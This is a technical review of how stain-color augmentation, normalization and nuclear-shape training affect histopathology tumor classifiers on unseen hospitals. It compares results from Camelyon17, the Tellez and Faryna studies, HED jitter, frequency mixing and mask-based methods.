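With only 5,000 examples, however, generic augmentation did help, because it stopped the model from memorizing individual examples by their noise features. Even domain-invariant augmentation beat unaugmented training when there were few domains. So when data are scarce, an augmentation can improve accuracy at new hospitals even if it doesn't remove the right features, and a gain from stain jitter doesn't by itself confirm the theorems' explanation.

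### Average loss and maximum loss

The regression analysis assumes random augmentation, which minimizes the average loss over colors. Worst-case training instead minimizes the maximum loss over a set of colors and gives a different guarantee.

A classifier whose error is 1%, averaged over patches and over the colors in the set, could still misclassify every patch under one color setting in a hundred, and a new hospital might stain that way. If the worst-case error is instead 1%, then for 99% of patches, no color in the set causes a mistake. The classifier's error will then be at most 1% at any hospital whose color change lies in the set, as long as the hospital's tissue resembles the tissue on which the developer measured the error.

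Worst-case training is stricter than necessary in one respect. A hospital applies roughly the same color change to all its patches, but worst-case training searches for the most damaging color for each patch separately. If a classifier gets half the patches wrong only when they are dark and the other half wrong only when they are pale, its error is at most 50% at any hospital, but its worst-case error is 100%.

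Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, set out when a search over transformations is equivalent to a search over hospitals. They assume that some function G(x, e) turns an underlying image x into the image that hospital e would produce, and that the relation between image and label is the same everywhere. The classifier with the lowest worst-hospital error is then the one that minimizes

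maximum over hospitals e of the average of loss(f(G(x, e)), y)

They use Camelyon17 as their running example but caution that for many problems it may be impossible to write G down. A stain model can stand in for G, but the equivalence no longer applies if a hospital's images also differ in blur.

The two objectives also have different drawbacks. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, compared them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with noise that could change each color value by up to 8 steps out of 255. They also tried a compromise that minimizes an upper bound on the highest loss that remains after excluding a small share of the worst perturbations. The last column gives the share of images that the classifier labeled correctly under at least 99% of random noise draws.

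| Training | Clean images | Random noise | Worst-case noise | 99% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 94.4% | 91.3% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 91.2% | 1.1% | 79.2% |
| Worst-case noise | 84.4% | 84.2% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| Compromise | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

Training on random noise gave no protection against worst-case noise, and training on worst-case noise lowered accuracy on clean images by ten points. The gap between random and worst-case perturbation is probably smaller for stain color, because a stain model has perhaps eight parameters, while each of these photographs has 3,072 color values that can change independently.

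Neither objective constrains the classifier outside the set of allowed colors. If a classifier has zero loss on every allowed color, changing its predictions on blurred patches leaves both the average and the maximum loss over the set at zero. Its behavior on blurred patches therefore depends on how the network extrapolates, which only experiments can show.

Experiments on ordinary photographs give mixed evidence on whether augmentation improves robustness to other kinds of corruption. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) reports that the error on a corrupted image depends strongly on how similar the corruption looks to the training augmentations, and that models often generalize poorly to dissimilar corruptions. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reports that every augmentation that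 produced some images close to the originals improved overall robustness across corruptions, adversarial attacks and changes of domain. HED jitter produces such images, so it could have some benefit beyond color, but neither objective guarantees it.

### How well the assumptions fit stained tissue

Gao and colleagues' theorems assume a linear model in which each feature is a separate number. In a real patch, color and structure share the same pixels, and a deep network combines them in nonlinear ways. The theorems also assume that training and test hospitals come from the same distribution, whereas the test hospital in WILDS was chosen because it looked the most distinctive. The formulas are therefore better evidence about which quantities matter than about how large any gain would be.

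The theory also assumes infinite data per hospital, but the WILDS training patches come from only 30 slides. WILDS may therefore be closer to the simulation with 5,000 examples, where almost any augmentation helped.

A more serious problem is the assumption that stain color is independent of the label. In *Beyond Morphology*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) trained simple classifiers on color statistics alone. Their best classifiers reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 85% at separating invasive breast cancer from normal tissue, and 89% at separating benign from malignant breast tumors at 100× magnification. One reason is that malignant nuclei tend to contain more DNA and so take up more hematoxylin. But color can also reveal which laboratory an image came from, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. Both accuracies are also the best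 of twelve combinations of features and classifiers. At 200× magnification, the best combination scored 39%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, which casts some doubt on the other breast tumor results.

HED jitter preserves part of this information. It applies the same scaling and shift to every pixel in a patch, so nuclei usually stay darker than their surroundings and crowded nuclei still fill more of the patch. It hides absolute darkness, which depends on both the tissue's biology and the laboratory.

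Camelyon17 also departs from the linear model in how spurious features help prediction. In the model, they help only by revealing the hospital. In the WILDS data, half of each hospital's patches are tumor, so knowing the hospital doesn't by itself help to predict the label. Gao and colleagues instead point to the color histograms of tumor and healthy patches, which differ enough in the training hospitals for a simple color threshold to be useful. That shortcut may well fail at a new hospital, but the theorems don't cover it.

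The last assumption is that the augmentation replaces all the spurious features and leaves everything else unchanged. HED jitter only shifts colors within a range around their original values. Suppose the average hematoxylin concentration is 0.5 at one hospital and 0.7 at another. With s = 0.05, jitter spreads these averages over 0.425 to 0.575 and 0.615 to 0.785, so the classifier can still tell the hospitals apart perfectly. With s = 0.2, the ranges are 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.36 to 1.04, which overlap heavily.

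Stain jitter also leaves sharpness, compression and other spurious features unchanged. The argument behind the first bound still applies to the spurious dimensions that jitter doesn't randomize, so we can calculate what partial randomization would achieve in the simulated setting with three training hospitals, as in WILDS.

| Spurious dimensions randomized | Domain-dependent dimensions left | Minimum excess risk, as a share of C |
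|---|---|---|
| 0 of 500 | 505 | 99% |
| 250 of 500 | 255 | 99% |
| 400 of 500 | 105 | 97% |
| 490 of 500 | 15 | 80% |
| 500 of 500 | 5 | 40% |

On these numbers, an augmentation that dealt with four-fifths of the spurious dimensions would have almost no benefit. Yet in Gao and colleagues' experiments with three training hospitals, stain jitter raised accuracy at the WILDS test hospital by 25 points. The most likely explanation is that the theoretical model gives all 500 spurious dimensions the same variance, while in real slides a few dimensions of color account for much of the difference between hospitals.

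Randomizing too much seems to do less harm in practice than the theorems imply. Gao and colleagues tested this on wildlife photographs, where the habitat in the background helps identify the animal. A classifier trained with animals pasted only onto backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species scored 36.5 out of 100 on new cameras, with all species weighted equally. Pasting animals onto any background, which scrambles the habitat, gave 34.7, still well above the 30.2 without augmentation. They didn't run the equivalent test on tissue, where it would mean randomizing features linked to cancer stage.

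## The 2019 nine-laboratory experiment on augmentation and normalization

In *The importance of stain normalization in colorectal tissue classification with convolutional networks* (2017), Ciompi, Geessink and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands trained a network on 74 slides of rectal cancer and tested it on patches of colorectal tissue from another source. The network identified the tissue type correctly in 51.0% of the patches without normalization, 75.6% when they normalized the test patches, and 79.7% when they normalized the training patches too. They concluded that normalization was "a necessary step". However, they augmented the training patches only by rotating them, so the experiment couldn't show whether a network trained on varied colors would still need normalization.

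Many of the same researchers later compared normalization and augmentation directly. Tellez and colleagues trained 760 networks with different combinations of the two and tested them on images stained and scanned under conditions not found in the training data.

### Four tasks, one training hospital

Every network learned from Radboud slides alone. The table lists the four tasks and the nine test sets.

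| Task | Radboud slides for training / validation / internal test | External test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Find metastases in lymph nodes | 4 / 3 / 3 | Utrecht, Canisius-Wilhelmina, Rijnstate and LabPON, 10 slides each |
| Find dividing cells in breast tumors | 6 / 4 / 4 | A public set of 50 cases |
| Find epithelium (the cells that line glands) in the prostate | 13 / 6 / 6 | 10 Radboud slides with different staining and scanning; 20 slides from a public set |
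| Identify tissue types in colorectal cancer | 24 / 15 / 15 | 74 slides from LabPON; about 4,000 patches from a public Heidelberg set |

The lymph-node slides come from Camelyon17. Koh and colleagues describe their WILDS test as similar to this task, but they trained on slides from three hospitals, while Tellez and colleagues used slides from only one.

The networks had nine convolutional layers and about 5 million weights, and they classified patches of 128 by 128 pixels. Tellez and colleagues kept the architecture and training procedure the same and varied only the treatment of color and the other augmentations.

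They compared five ways of preparing the images:

- no normalization
- Macenko normalization
- the lookup-table method that Ciompi and colleagues had used, which detects nuclei to help match a slide's colors to a template
- a style-transfer network
- a new network of their own, which they trained to restore the original colors of heavily augmented Radboud patches

They combined each of these with seven levels of augmentation. The basic level only rotated and mirrored the patches. The "morphology" level added changes of scale, elastic distortion, noise and blur, and the next level added random brightness and contrast. The last four levels kept all of this and added either HED jitter or random shifts of hue and saturation (HSV), each in a light and a strong version. Comparing these four with the brightness and contrast level therefore isolates the effect of varying the color itself.

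As a control, they also converted images to grayscale, using only the three levels without HED or HSV changes. This brought the total to 38 combinations, or 152 configurations across the four tasks. They trained each configuration five times from different random starting points.

For each of the five repeats, the researchers converted the combinations' AUCs to ranks and merged the ranks from all the test sets into one overall order. The reported ranking is a combination's average position across the repeats, so it can range from 1.0 (first every time) to 38.0 (last every time).

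### Color augmentation mattered most

The table below shows the main results without normalization, together with the best grayscale result. The last four columns give AUCs on four of the nine test sets.

| Images | Augmentation | Average position | Lymph node, Utrecht | Lymph node, LabPON | Prostate, public set | Colorectal, Heidelberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | HED-light | 1.2 | 0.968 | 0.976 | 0.879 | 0.895 |
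| Color | HSV-strong | 4.7 | 0.973 | 0.965 | 0.886 | 0.903 |
| Color | HED-strong | 8.1 | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.872 | 0.921 |
| Grayscale | Brightness and contrast | 12.2 | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.851 | 0.885 |
| Color | HSV-light | 17.4 | 0.930 | 0.951 | 0.905 | 0.894 |
| Color | Brightness and contrast | 36.2 | 0.177 | 0.634 | 0.704 | 0.761 |

HED-light augmentation without normalization ranked first overall. Networks trained on color images without HED or HSV augmentation did badly on most test sets, even though their training included large random changes in brightness (up to 35%) and contrast (up to 50%).

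The gain at other laboratories cost very little at Radboud. Color augmentation lowered performance on Radboud's own test slides by less than 1%.

The rankings exaggerate the differences between the leading methods. HED-light and HSV-strong are 3.5 places apart, but their AUCs averaged over the nine test sets are 0.949 and 0.947, and HSV-strong has the higher AUC on five of the nine. HED-strong averages 0.944 and HSV-light 0.933. With 38 competing methods and many AUCs within 0.01 of each other, a small difference in AUC can move a method several places.

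The ranking also changed between versions of the study. An earlier version compared 24 combinations, and the researchers' own normalization network with HSV-light augmentation came first, with an average rank of 1.7. HSV-strong and HED-light without normalization followed at 4.5 and 4.8. The final version added Macenko normalization and the style-transfer network, and HED-light without normalization came first. Both versions support using color augmentation, but neither is good evidence for choosing one leading method over another.

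### An AUC below 0.5

The lowest value in the table is 0.177, at Utrecht. For a randomly chosen pair of one tumor patch and one healthy patch, these networks give the tumor patch the higher tumor score only 17.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Their scores therefore do distinguish the two kinds of tissue, but are usually higher for the healthy patch.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis*, explain that an AUC below 0.5 can result from telling the software that high values indicate disease when low values do. Reversing the direction then fixes this. Here, reversing the scores would raise the AUC at Utrecht to 0.823 but lower the same networks' AUC at Canisius-Wilhelmina from 0.899 to 0.101. A new hospital couldn't tell which way to read the scores without labeled slides of its own.

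A uniform shift in the scores would not have changed the AUC, so something about Utrecht's images must have affected the scores of tumor and healthy patches differently.

These networks were trained on slides from only one hospital, Radboud, so they can't have used color to tell hospitals apart, as classifiers do in Gao and colleagues' model. They must have learned some link between color and tumor in the Radboud slides that failed or reversed elsewhere.

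The Radboud group found the same problem two years later. In *Tailoring automated data augmentation to H&E-stained histopathology*, Faryna, van der Laak and Litjens (2021) trained nearly identical networks on Radboud's lymph-node slides. In each of six runs, they used two of the four outside hospitals for validation and the other two for testing. The table gives the range of AUCs without augmentation, including results on the validation hospitals.

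| Hospital | Scanner | AUC in five of the runs | AUC in the run validated on Utrecht and LabPON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canisius-Wilhelmina | Same machine as Radboud | 0.736–0.903 | 0.682 |
| Rijnstate | Same machine as Radboud | 0.640–0.836 | 0.616 |
| LabPON | Philips | 0.202–0.285 | 0.690 |
| Utrecht | Hamamatsu | 0.104–0.115 | 0.838 |

The scanner details come from Litjens and colleagues. The scores reversed only at the two hospitals whose slides went through a different scanner, which suggests that the scanner contributed to the damaging color change. With only two hospitals in each group, the pattern could also be a coincidence caused by differences in staining.

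The last column shows how unstable these networks were. Faryna and colleagues kept the version of each network with the lowest validation loss. The reversal disappeared when the validation data included both Utrecht and LabPON, but not when it included Utrecht and one of the other two hospitals.

Adding the HED-light augmentation of Tellez and colleagues, which was designed to imitate staining, raised the average test AUC from 0.450 to 0.958. At Utrecht and LabPON, which used different scanners from Radboud, the AUC reached 0.965 and 0.970, slightly higher than at the two hospitals that shared Radboud's scanner. This is some evidence that robustness to stain changes carries over to scanner changes, but only to the part of a scanner's effect that resembles a change of color.

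### Generic colors and no color at all

HED jitter changes the estimated amounts of the dyes, whereas HSV shifts don't model staining. HSV-strong still did about as well as HED-light. Its hue setting ranges from −1 to 1, which in the usual units covers the whole color wheel, so it can turn pink tissue green. No laboratory produces green H&E slides, but training on green images doesn't seem to have harmed the classifier. A network trained on the same tumor in pink, green and blue can't rely on the tumor's exact hue, so it will probably also work on slides from a hospital whose pink is slightly different.

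HSV-light, whose hue and saturation settings range only from −0.1 to 0.1, had an AUC of 0.888 at Canisius-Wilhelmina, compared with 0.955 for HSV-strong. But it had the highest AUC of the unnormalized methods on the public prostate set. The range of colors therefore seems to matter more than whether they are realistic, although the best range can differ between tissues.

If hue is mostly a distraction, removing it should also improve results. On lymph-node images from the four outside hospitals, converting to grayscale helped almost as much as varying the color. With brightness and contrast changes, the average AUC was 0.613 for color images and 0.954 for grayscale ones, while HED-light on color images reached 0.961.

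Tellez and colleagues conclude from grayscale's lower rank that color carries useful information, but that it can mislead a network trained without suitable augmentation. The AUCs suggest that this information helps little in most of their tasks. HED-light's AUC exceeded grayscale's by 0.001 on LabPON's colorectal slides, 0.010 on the Heidelberg set and 0.028 on the public prostate set. Color augmentation lets the network use helpful relative color differences, such as the contrast between nuclei and their surroundings, whereas grayscale removes the hue part of that contrast.

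Grayscale images still differ in darkness. When the researchers augmented them only by rotation and mirroring, the AUC on LabPON's lymph nodes was 0.692. It rose to 0.962 with the full brightness and contrast level of augmentation. The networks therefore had to be trained on varied darkness, in addition to losing their dependence on hue.

### What normalization added

Macenko normalization ranked no higher than 13.9 with any augmentation, below three of the unnormalized combinations and below grayscale. The researchers' own normalization network ranked higher. With HSV-strong, for example, it reached 6.6, but this was still below HED-light alone. In the earlier version of the study, the top ten combinations all included HED or HSV augmentation, whatever the normalization.

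Normalization without color augmentation helps, but less than HED-light augmentation. Faryna and colleagues tested the same normalization network with no augmentation at all, and the average AUC at outside hospitals was 0.893, compared with 0.958 for HED-light. At Utrecht, normalization removed most of the loss in AUC, and both approaches reached 0.965. Normalization helped less at Rijnstate, whose images came from Radboud's own scanner. It reached an AUC of only 0.815 there, compared with 0.943 for HED-light.

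Combining augmentation and normalization clearly helped on one test set, the Heidelberg patches. These come from the same public collection that Ciompi and colleagues used in 2017, so they can be used to check that study's conclusion.

| Augmentation | AUC without normalization | AUC with lookup-table normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and mirroring | 0.705 | 0.888 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.761 | 0.922 |
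| HED-light | 0.895 | 0.940 |
| HED-strong | 0.921 | 0.946 |

The first row matches the 2017 finding that normalization greatly improves a network trained without color variation. But HED-strong alone did better than normalization with rotation and mirroring, so normalization was useful here but not necessary. On LabPON's colorectal slides, however, adding the same normalization to HED-strong lowered the AUC from 0.967 to 0.956.

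### The recommendations and the cost in time

Tellez and colleagues recommend always using HED or HSV augmentation. They say developers can add network-based normalization for more robust performance, or leave it out when computing resources are limited, which is substantially faster with a negligible loss of performance.

Normalization adds work for every new slide. *A Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Color Normalization Methods in Histopathology* (2026) reports timings from a workstation with a 40-core processor and an NVIDIA A100 graphics card. Macenko normalization took 11.5 milliseconds per tile, or about 2 minutes for 10,000 tiles and 19 minutes for 100,000. Vahadane normalization took 232 milliseconds per tile, or about 39 minutes for 10,000 tiles and 6.4 hours for 100,000. At 10,000 tiles per slide, Macenko would add little delay to a single slide, but a laboratory that scans hundreds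 of slides a day would need several machines to use Vahadane.

The researchers also advise developers to use light color augmentation with normalization and strong augmentation without it. This is sensible because normalization brings a new hospital's colors closer to those in the training data, so augmentation has less variation to cover. The HSV results are consistent with this advice. HSV-strong did much better than HSV-light without normalization, and HSV-light did very well after network normalization in the earlier version of the study.

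The HED results don't fit the general rule about strength. Without normalization, HED-light ranks 1.2 and HED-strong 8.1, and HED-light has the higher AUC on all nine test sets except Heidelberg. The researchers also set the HED and HSV ranges separately, so "light" and "strong" mean different things for the two methods. A developer who follows the table would choose HED-light or HSV-strong and treat the rule with caution.

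### How far the results reach

Tellez and colleagues chose the ranges for every augmentation by eye. Several of them had helped assemble Camelyon17, so they knew what slides from the test hospitals looked like. A developer who had not seen slides from the target laboratory would have less information for choosing the ranges.

Faryna and colleagues tested whether an automatic search would do better than these hand-picked ranges. For every training patch, their procedure draws up to three transformations from a list that includes HED and HSV shifts, blends of contrast and brightness, rotation and shearing, and gives each a random strength below a shared limit. Choosing the limit and the number of transformations required labeled images from two outside hospitals for testing. The average test AUC was 0.964, against 0.958 for the hand-tuned HED-light method, a small but statistically significant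 difference. The automatic method did worse at LabPON (0.954 against 0.970). The hand-tuned ranges were therefore close to what a search could find on this task.

The test sets probably make the gains look larger than a typical hospital would see. Tellez and colleagues describe every test set as substantially different in color from the training images, but in Dunn and colleagues' survey of 247 laboratories, most slides differed only slightly from the average color. Color augmentation recovers less accuracy when a new laboratory's colors are already close to those in the training data.

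The lymph-node training data also came from only four slides, out of ten that supplied about 300,000 patches for training, validation and internal testing. Gao and colleagues' simulation suggests that almost any augmentation can help when data are scarce. But in this experiment, networks trained with rotation, distortion and brightness changes still had poor AUCs on several test sets, so greater variety alone can't explain the large gains from HED and HSV augmentation.

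All the networks were small by current standards and were trained from random weights. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, call normalization and color augmentation remedies from "the supervised era", before developers began building on large encoders pretrained on unlabeled slides. An encoder pretrained on slides from many laboratories may depend less on color than the 2019 networks did, or it may have learned other features that distinguish laboratories.

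Tellez and colleagues tested only patch classification. They expect the conclusions to hold for outlining structures and classifying whole slides, because staining causes the same problem in those tasks. That is plausible, but their only metric was AUC, which doesn't measure errors at a fixed cutoff. A system that diagnoses whole slides by counting the patches that score above a cutoff could still make such errors.

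The experiment also offers little evidence about blur. The morphology level included Gaussian blur, but with a maximum width of 0.1. If this is in pixels, the usual unit, neighboring pixels contribute practically nothing and the image stays just as sharp. The networks therefore trained on images that varied widely in color but hardly at all in sharpness. Their good results at Utrecht and LabPON show that they tolerated whatever differences in sharpness existed between those scanners and Radboud's, but the experiment didn't vary sharpness separately from color.

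## Random stain augmentation on held-out hospitals

Tellez and colleagues trained their networks on slides from one hospital. Gao and colleagues tested HED jitter on the WILDS split of Camelyon17, which uses three hospitals for training, a fourth for validation and a fifth for testing. They trained a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with about 7 million weights, from random starting weights. They used a short tuning search to choose the jitter's budget s between 0.05 and 0.1, the lighter part of the range that Tellez and colleagues covered.

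### Jitter against general-purpose methods

The table compares jitter with unaugmented training and seven methods that use no knowledge of staining. Gao and colleagues ran each method 20 times. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in the average over those runs.

| Method | What it does | Accuracy, training hospitals | Accuracy, test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
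| Unaugmented | Nothing extra | 89.3% (2.0) | 65.2% (2.6) |
| RandAugment | Applies random edits, such as rotation and contrast changes | 94.9% (1.0) | 75.3% (1.7) |
| LISA | Mixes patches with the same label from different hospitals | 91.0% (1.6) | 73.6% (1.4) |
| MixUp | Blends two patches and their labels | 86.9% (2.2) | 69.4% (2.1) |
| CutMix | Pastes part of one patch into another | 84.7% (2.6) | 60.9% (2.2) |
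| DANN | Penalizes features that reveal the hospital | 86.1% (2.1) | 64.5% (1.9) |
| IRM | Seeks one classifier that is optimal at every hospital | 88.0% (2.3) | 62.4% (3.1) |
| DeepCORAL | Matches feature statistics between hospitals | 92.3% (1.1) | 62.3% (3.0) |
| HED jitter | Varies stain amounts | 96.7% (0.1) | 90.5% (0.9) |

HED jitter beat RandAugment, the best of the other methods, by 15.2 points at the test hospital but by only 1.8 points at the training hospitals (96.7% to 94.9%). Most of jitter's lead at the test hospital must therefore come from handling some difference between hospitals better, not from a general improvement in the classifier. Stain color is the obvious candidate for that difference.

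DANN, IRM and DeepCORAL, which are designed to learn features that work across hospitals without anyone specifying those features in advance, did no better than unaugmented training, and CutMix did worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that CutMix and MixUp can damage useful features by mixing the cell shapes of two patches.

Jitter also raised accuracy at the training hospitals by 7.4 points, whereas Tellez and colleagues saw a small loss. The difference is partly because the unaugmented networks' accuracy varied so widely between runs. A standard error of 2.0 over 20 runs implies a standard deviation of about 9 points, even on patches from slides used in training. One possible reason is that Gao and colleagues chose when to stop training by accuracy at the fourth hospital. If that accuracy fluctuates, they may have stopped when the network happened to do well at the fourth hospital but hadn't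 yet learned the training hospitals well.

### How much pretraining leaves for jitter to do

The gain was far smaller with a stronger pretrained model. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14, an image encoder with about 300 million weights that OpenAI had pretrained on captioned pictures from the internet. Jitter raised its score at the test hospital from 96.0% without augmentation to 97.1%, while its score at the training hospitals went from 99.5% to 99.4%.

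The extra 1.1 points are about 940 of the 85,054 test patches, a large difference compared with the variation over five runs. Jitter removed 28% of CLIP's errors, compared with 73% for the DenseNet trained from scratch. But CLIP without jitter was already 5.5 points ahead of the DenseNet with it. CLIP was trained on pictures taken in all kinds of light, so it has probably learned to recognize shapes across many colors, which leaves less for stain augmentation to fix.

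CLIP is also about 40 times larger than the DenseNet and has a different design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, provide a closer comparison because they also used a DenseNet-121, but pretrained it on unlabeled Camelyon17 patches. It reached 91.4% at the test hospital with no stain augmentation during fine-tuning, compared with 65.2% for Gao and colleagues' unaugmented DenseNet. So pretraining can produce a gain of this size without a larger network.

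Wang and colleagues, however, followed the procedure of *Connect Later* (2024), in which the unlabeled images include some from the target hospital. Their network had therefore processed images with the test hospital's colors, sharpness and compression before it was trained on any labels. CLIP was not deliberately given images from the test hospital, and neither were the DenseNets trained from scratch.

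*Connect Later* also gives a reason to combine pretraining with augmentation. It describes a simple artificial problem in which no augmentation of the training inputs can produce some of the target inputs, so augmentation alone leaves a high error. Pretraining on unlabeled target inputs can link these inputs to ones that augmentation does produce, so the labels carry over. In tissue, the inputs that augmentation can't produce might be blurred patches, since HED jitter doesn't blur. An encoder pretrained on the new hospital's slides could still learn to represent blurred and sharp nuclei similarly.

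### Mixing frequencies as well as colors

Wang and colleagues' own augmentation changes more than stain color. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole patch to fine ones a few pixels wide. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The software takes a training patch and a second patch from another training hospital, with amplitudes A₁ and A₂, and computes

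A = (1 − λ)A₁ + λA₂

for the waves in a randomly chosen square region of the spectrum, where λ is a random mixing weight. It then rebuilds the first patch from the new amplitudes and its original phases. The phases determine most of an image's structure, so the nuclei stay roughly where they were.

A patch's average color is the amplitude of its broadest component, so this mixing can change color without a model of the dyes. If the mixed region includes fine waves, mixing can also imitate differences in sharpness between scanners, because blur weakens those waves without shifting them. The amplitudes also depend on the tissue in the second patch, which adds changes that no scanner or laboratory would cause.

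Frequency mixing raised the pretrained network's accuracy at the test hospital from 91.4% to 95.3%. Blending the pixels of two patches instead lowered it to 69.8%, probably because a healthy patch can contain faint tumor cells and still carry the label "healthy". Adding a small amount of pixel blending to frequency mixing gave the best result, 96.3%. Wang and colleagues report that this combination also beat the same kind of pretraining followed by HED jitter, which is some evidence that varying more than stain color helps.

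They also tested how well each augmentation hides an image's origin by training networks to tell groups of patches apart. When both groups had the same label but came from different hospitals, the networks were wrong 1.5% of the time with no augmentation, only 2.9% with HED jitter, and 12.0% with the frequency-and-pixel method.

HED jitter therefore left the hospitals almost perfectly distinguishable, even though it raised the DenseNet's accuracy at a new hospital by 25 points. To become more robust, a classifier has to stop using color in ways that cause errors about tumors, but it can retain information about the hospital. It could still come to depend on the other differences between hospitals.

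RandAugment made the hospital harder to identify than either method did, with an error of 18.1%, but it also made the diagnosis harder to identify. When the two groups differed in both hospital and label, the networks were wrong 11.4% of the time under RandAugment and 0.4% under HED jitter.

### Training on one hospital at a time

Results from the single official test hospital can't show whether a method works in general, so several groups have trained on each Camelyon17 hospital in turn and tested on the other four. This is harder than using the official split because the training data include no variation in staining between hospitals.

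Wagner and colleagues tested HistAuGAN, their generative recoloring network, in this way. They fine-tuned a small pretrained ResNet18 with three kinds of augmentation and repeated everything three times. The geometric version only flipped and rotated the patches. The color version added strong changes in hue and saturation, along with blur and changes in brightness and contrast. The third version combined flips and rotations with HistAuGAN.

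Only 7% of their patches contained tumor, so they measured PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patches that contain tumor, and recall is the share of tumor patches that the classifier flags. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC of about 0.07, and a perfect classifier scores 1. HistAuGAN had the highest average at every held-out hospital. Its scores varied least between hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for color augmentation and 0.22 for geometric augmentation.

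The small spread matters here only because the averages were also higher, since a classifier that failed equally at every hospital would have a spread of zero. The spreads are also rough estimates. If each one comes from five hospital averages, the true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times as large, so the difference between 0.08 and 0.14 is uncertain. If the classifiers used the released HistAuGAN, which learned from all five hospitals, the comparison gave HistAuGAN an advantage.

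In *Single Domain Generalization via Normalised Cross-correlation Based Convolutions*, Chuah, Tennakoon and colleagues (2023) changed the network instead of the images. An ordinary convolution multiplies a small region of the image by a set of weights and adds up the results, so a brighter region gives a different output even if its pattern is the same. Their version first subtracts the region's mean and divides by its spread, which largely cancels uniform changes in brightness and contrast. Without any augmentation, a network using it had a higher AUC than an ordinary network, whichever hospital they trained on. It also beat random convolution, an augmentation that passes each image through a random filter. Combining the two worked better than either alone.

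### Nuclear shape and color

Cancer changes the size, shape and arrangement of nuclei, and these depend much less on the laboratory than color does. Tomar, Binder and Kleppe (2024), in *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?*, built this into training. A separate network, HoVer-Net, first outlines the nuclei in each training patch and produces a black-and-white mask. The classifier then processes both the patch and the mask, which gives two internal descriptions, z and z′, and two predictions, ŷ and ŷ′. Training minimizes

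λ‖z − z′‖² + loss(ŷ, y) + loss(ŷ′, y)

The first term pulls the description of the stained patch toward that of the mask, which contains no color or texture. Half the time, the software also blacks out everything in the patch except the nuclei, which makes the two descriptions easier to match. New slides don't need masks, so the method adds no work after training.

Tomar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ordinary photographs, ten times on each hospital. Their color augmentation changed brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 50% and hue by up to 0.3 of the color wheel, and added slight blur; it did not use HED jitter. The table shows accuracy with neither method, each one alone, and both together.

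| Trained on | Tested on | Neither | Color only | Masks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 0 | Other four hospitals | 72.8% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| Hospital 1 | Other four hospitals | 65.9% | 78.9% | 92.5% | 92.2% |
| Hospital 2 | Other four hospitals | 64.1% | 89.3% | 90.1% | 92.9% |
| Hospital 3 | Other four hospitals | 55.0% | 74.8% | 82.1% | 90.4% |
| Hospital 4 | Other four hospitals | 53.8% | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.7% |
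| Average of the five | Other four hospitals | 62.4% | 85.5% | 89.2% | 91.8% |
| Average of the five | BCSS | 56.3% | 71.7% | 72.3% | 78.8% |
| Average of the five | Ocelot | 54.5% | 65.6% | 67.3% | 70.6% |

BCSS contains primary breast tumors, and Ocelot contains tumors from six other organs, including the kidney, prostate and stomach. Tomar and colleagues used both datasets only once, to evaluate the finished networks, which makes them a cleaner test than Camelyon17. Every method lost accuracy on them, partly because the task changes. Epithelial cells are almost certainly cancer in a lymph node but can be healthy in the breast.

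Masks add 26.8 points on Camelyon17 compared with plain training, but only 6.3 compared with training on randomly varied colors. Their gain over color augmentation is 7.1 points on BCSS and 5.0 on Ocelot. A few lines of color augmentation therefore achieve most of the gain from shape-based training on Camelyon17, presumably because both methods stop the network from relying on color.

The remaining gain varies widely between hospitals. Masks raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points for hospitals 1 and 3, where color augmentation alone had left it below 80%, and changed it by −1.3 to 3.6 points for the other three. They seem most useful as a safeguard for hospitals where color augmentation falls short.

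RandStainNA alone reached 63.6% on Camelyon17, barely above plain training. This is expected because the training images that supply its colors all come from one hospital. Adding the generic color changes raised the result to 87.4%, slightly above the 85.5% from those changes alone.

Further experiments confirm that the mask-trained networks use the nuclei. When Tomar and colleagues filled every nucleus with a flat, nucleus-like color, accuracy hardly changed. When they removed the nuclei and filled the gaps with surrounding tissue, accuracy fell to chance. Removing the matching term but keeping color augmentation lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 87.8%.

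The mask-trained networks were also more robust to most of eight artificial corruptions, including blur, noise and JPEG compression, which no stain model can produce. A blurred nucleus keeps its rough outline and position, so blur should do less harm to a classifier that relies on them.

*MorphGen* (Khan, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) also trains with nuclear masks, but uses a contrastive loss that pulls each patch toward its own mask and pushes it away from the masks of other patches. It scored 95.4% on Camelyon17 without color augmentation and 95.6% with it. The corresponding scores were 72.0% and 72.2% on Ocelot, and 77.5% and 77.4% on BCSS. Both BCSS scores are slightly below the 78.8% of Tomar and colleagues' combined method.

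MorphGen's contrastive loss uses augmented copies of the patches, so even the version labeled as unaugmented may have trained on varied colors. The experiment therefore can't show that a good enough shape-based method makes color augmentation unnecessary.

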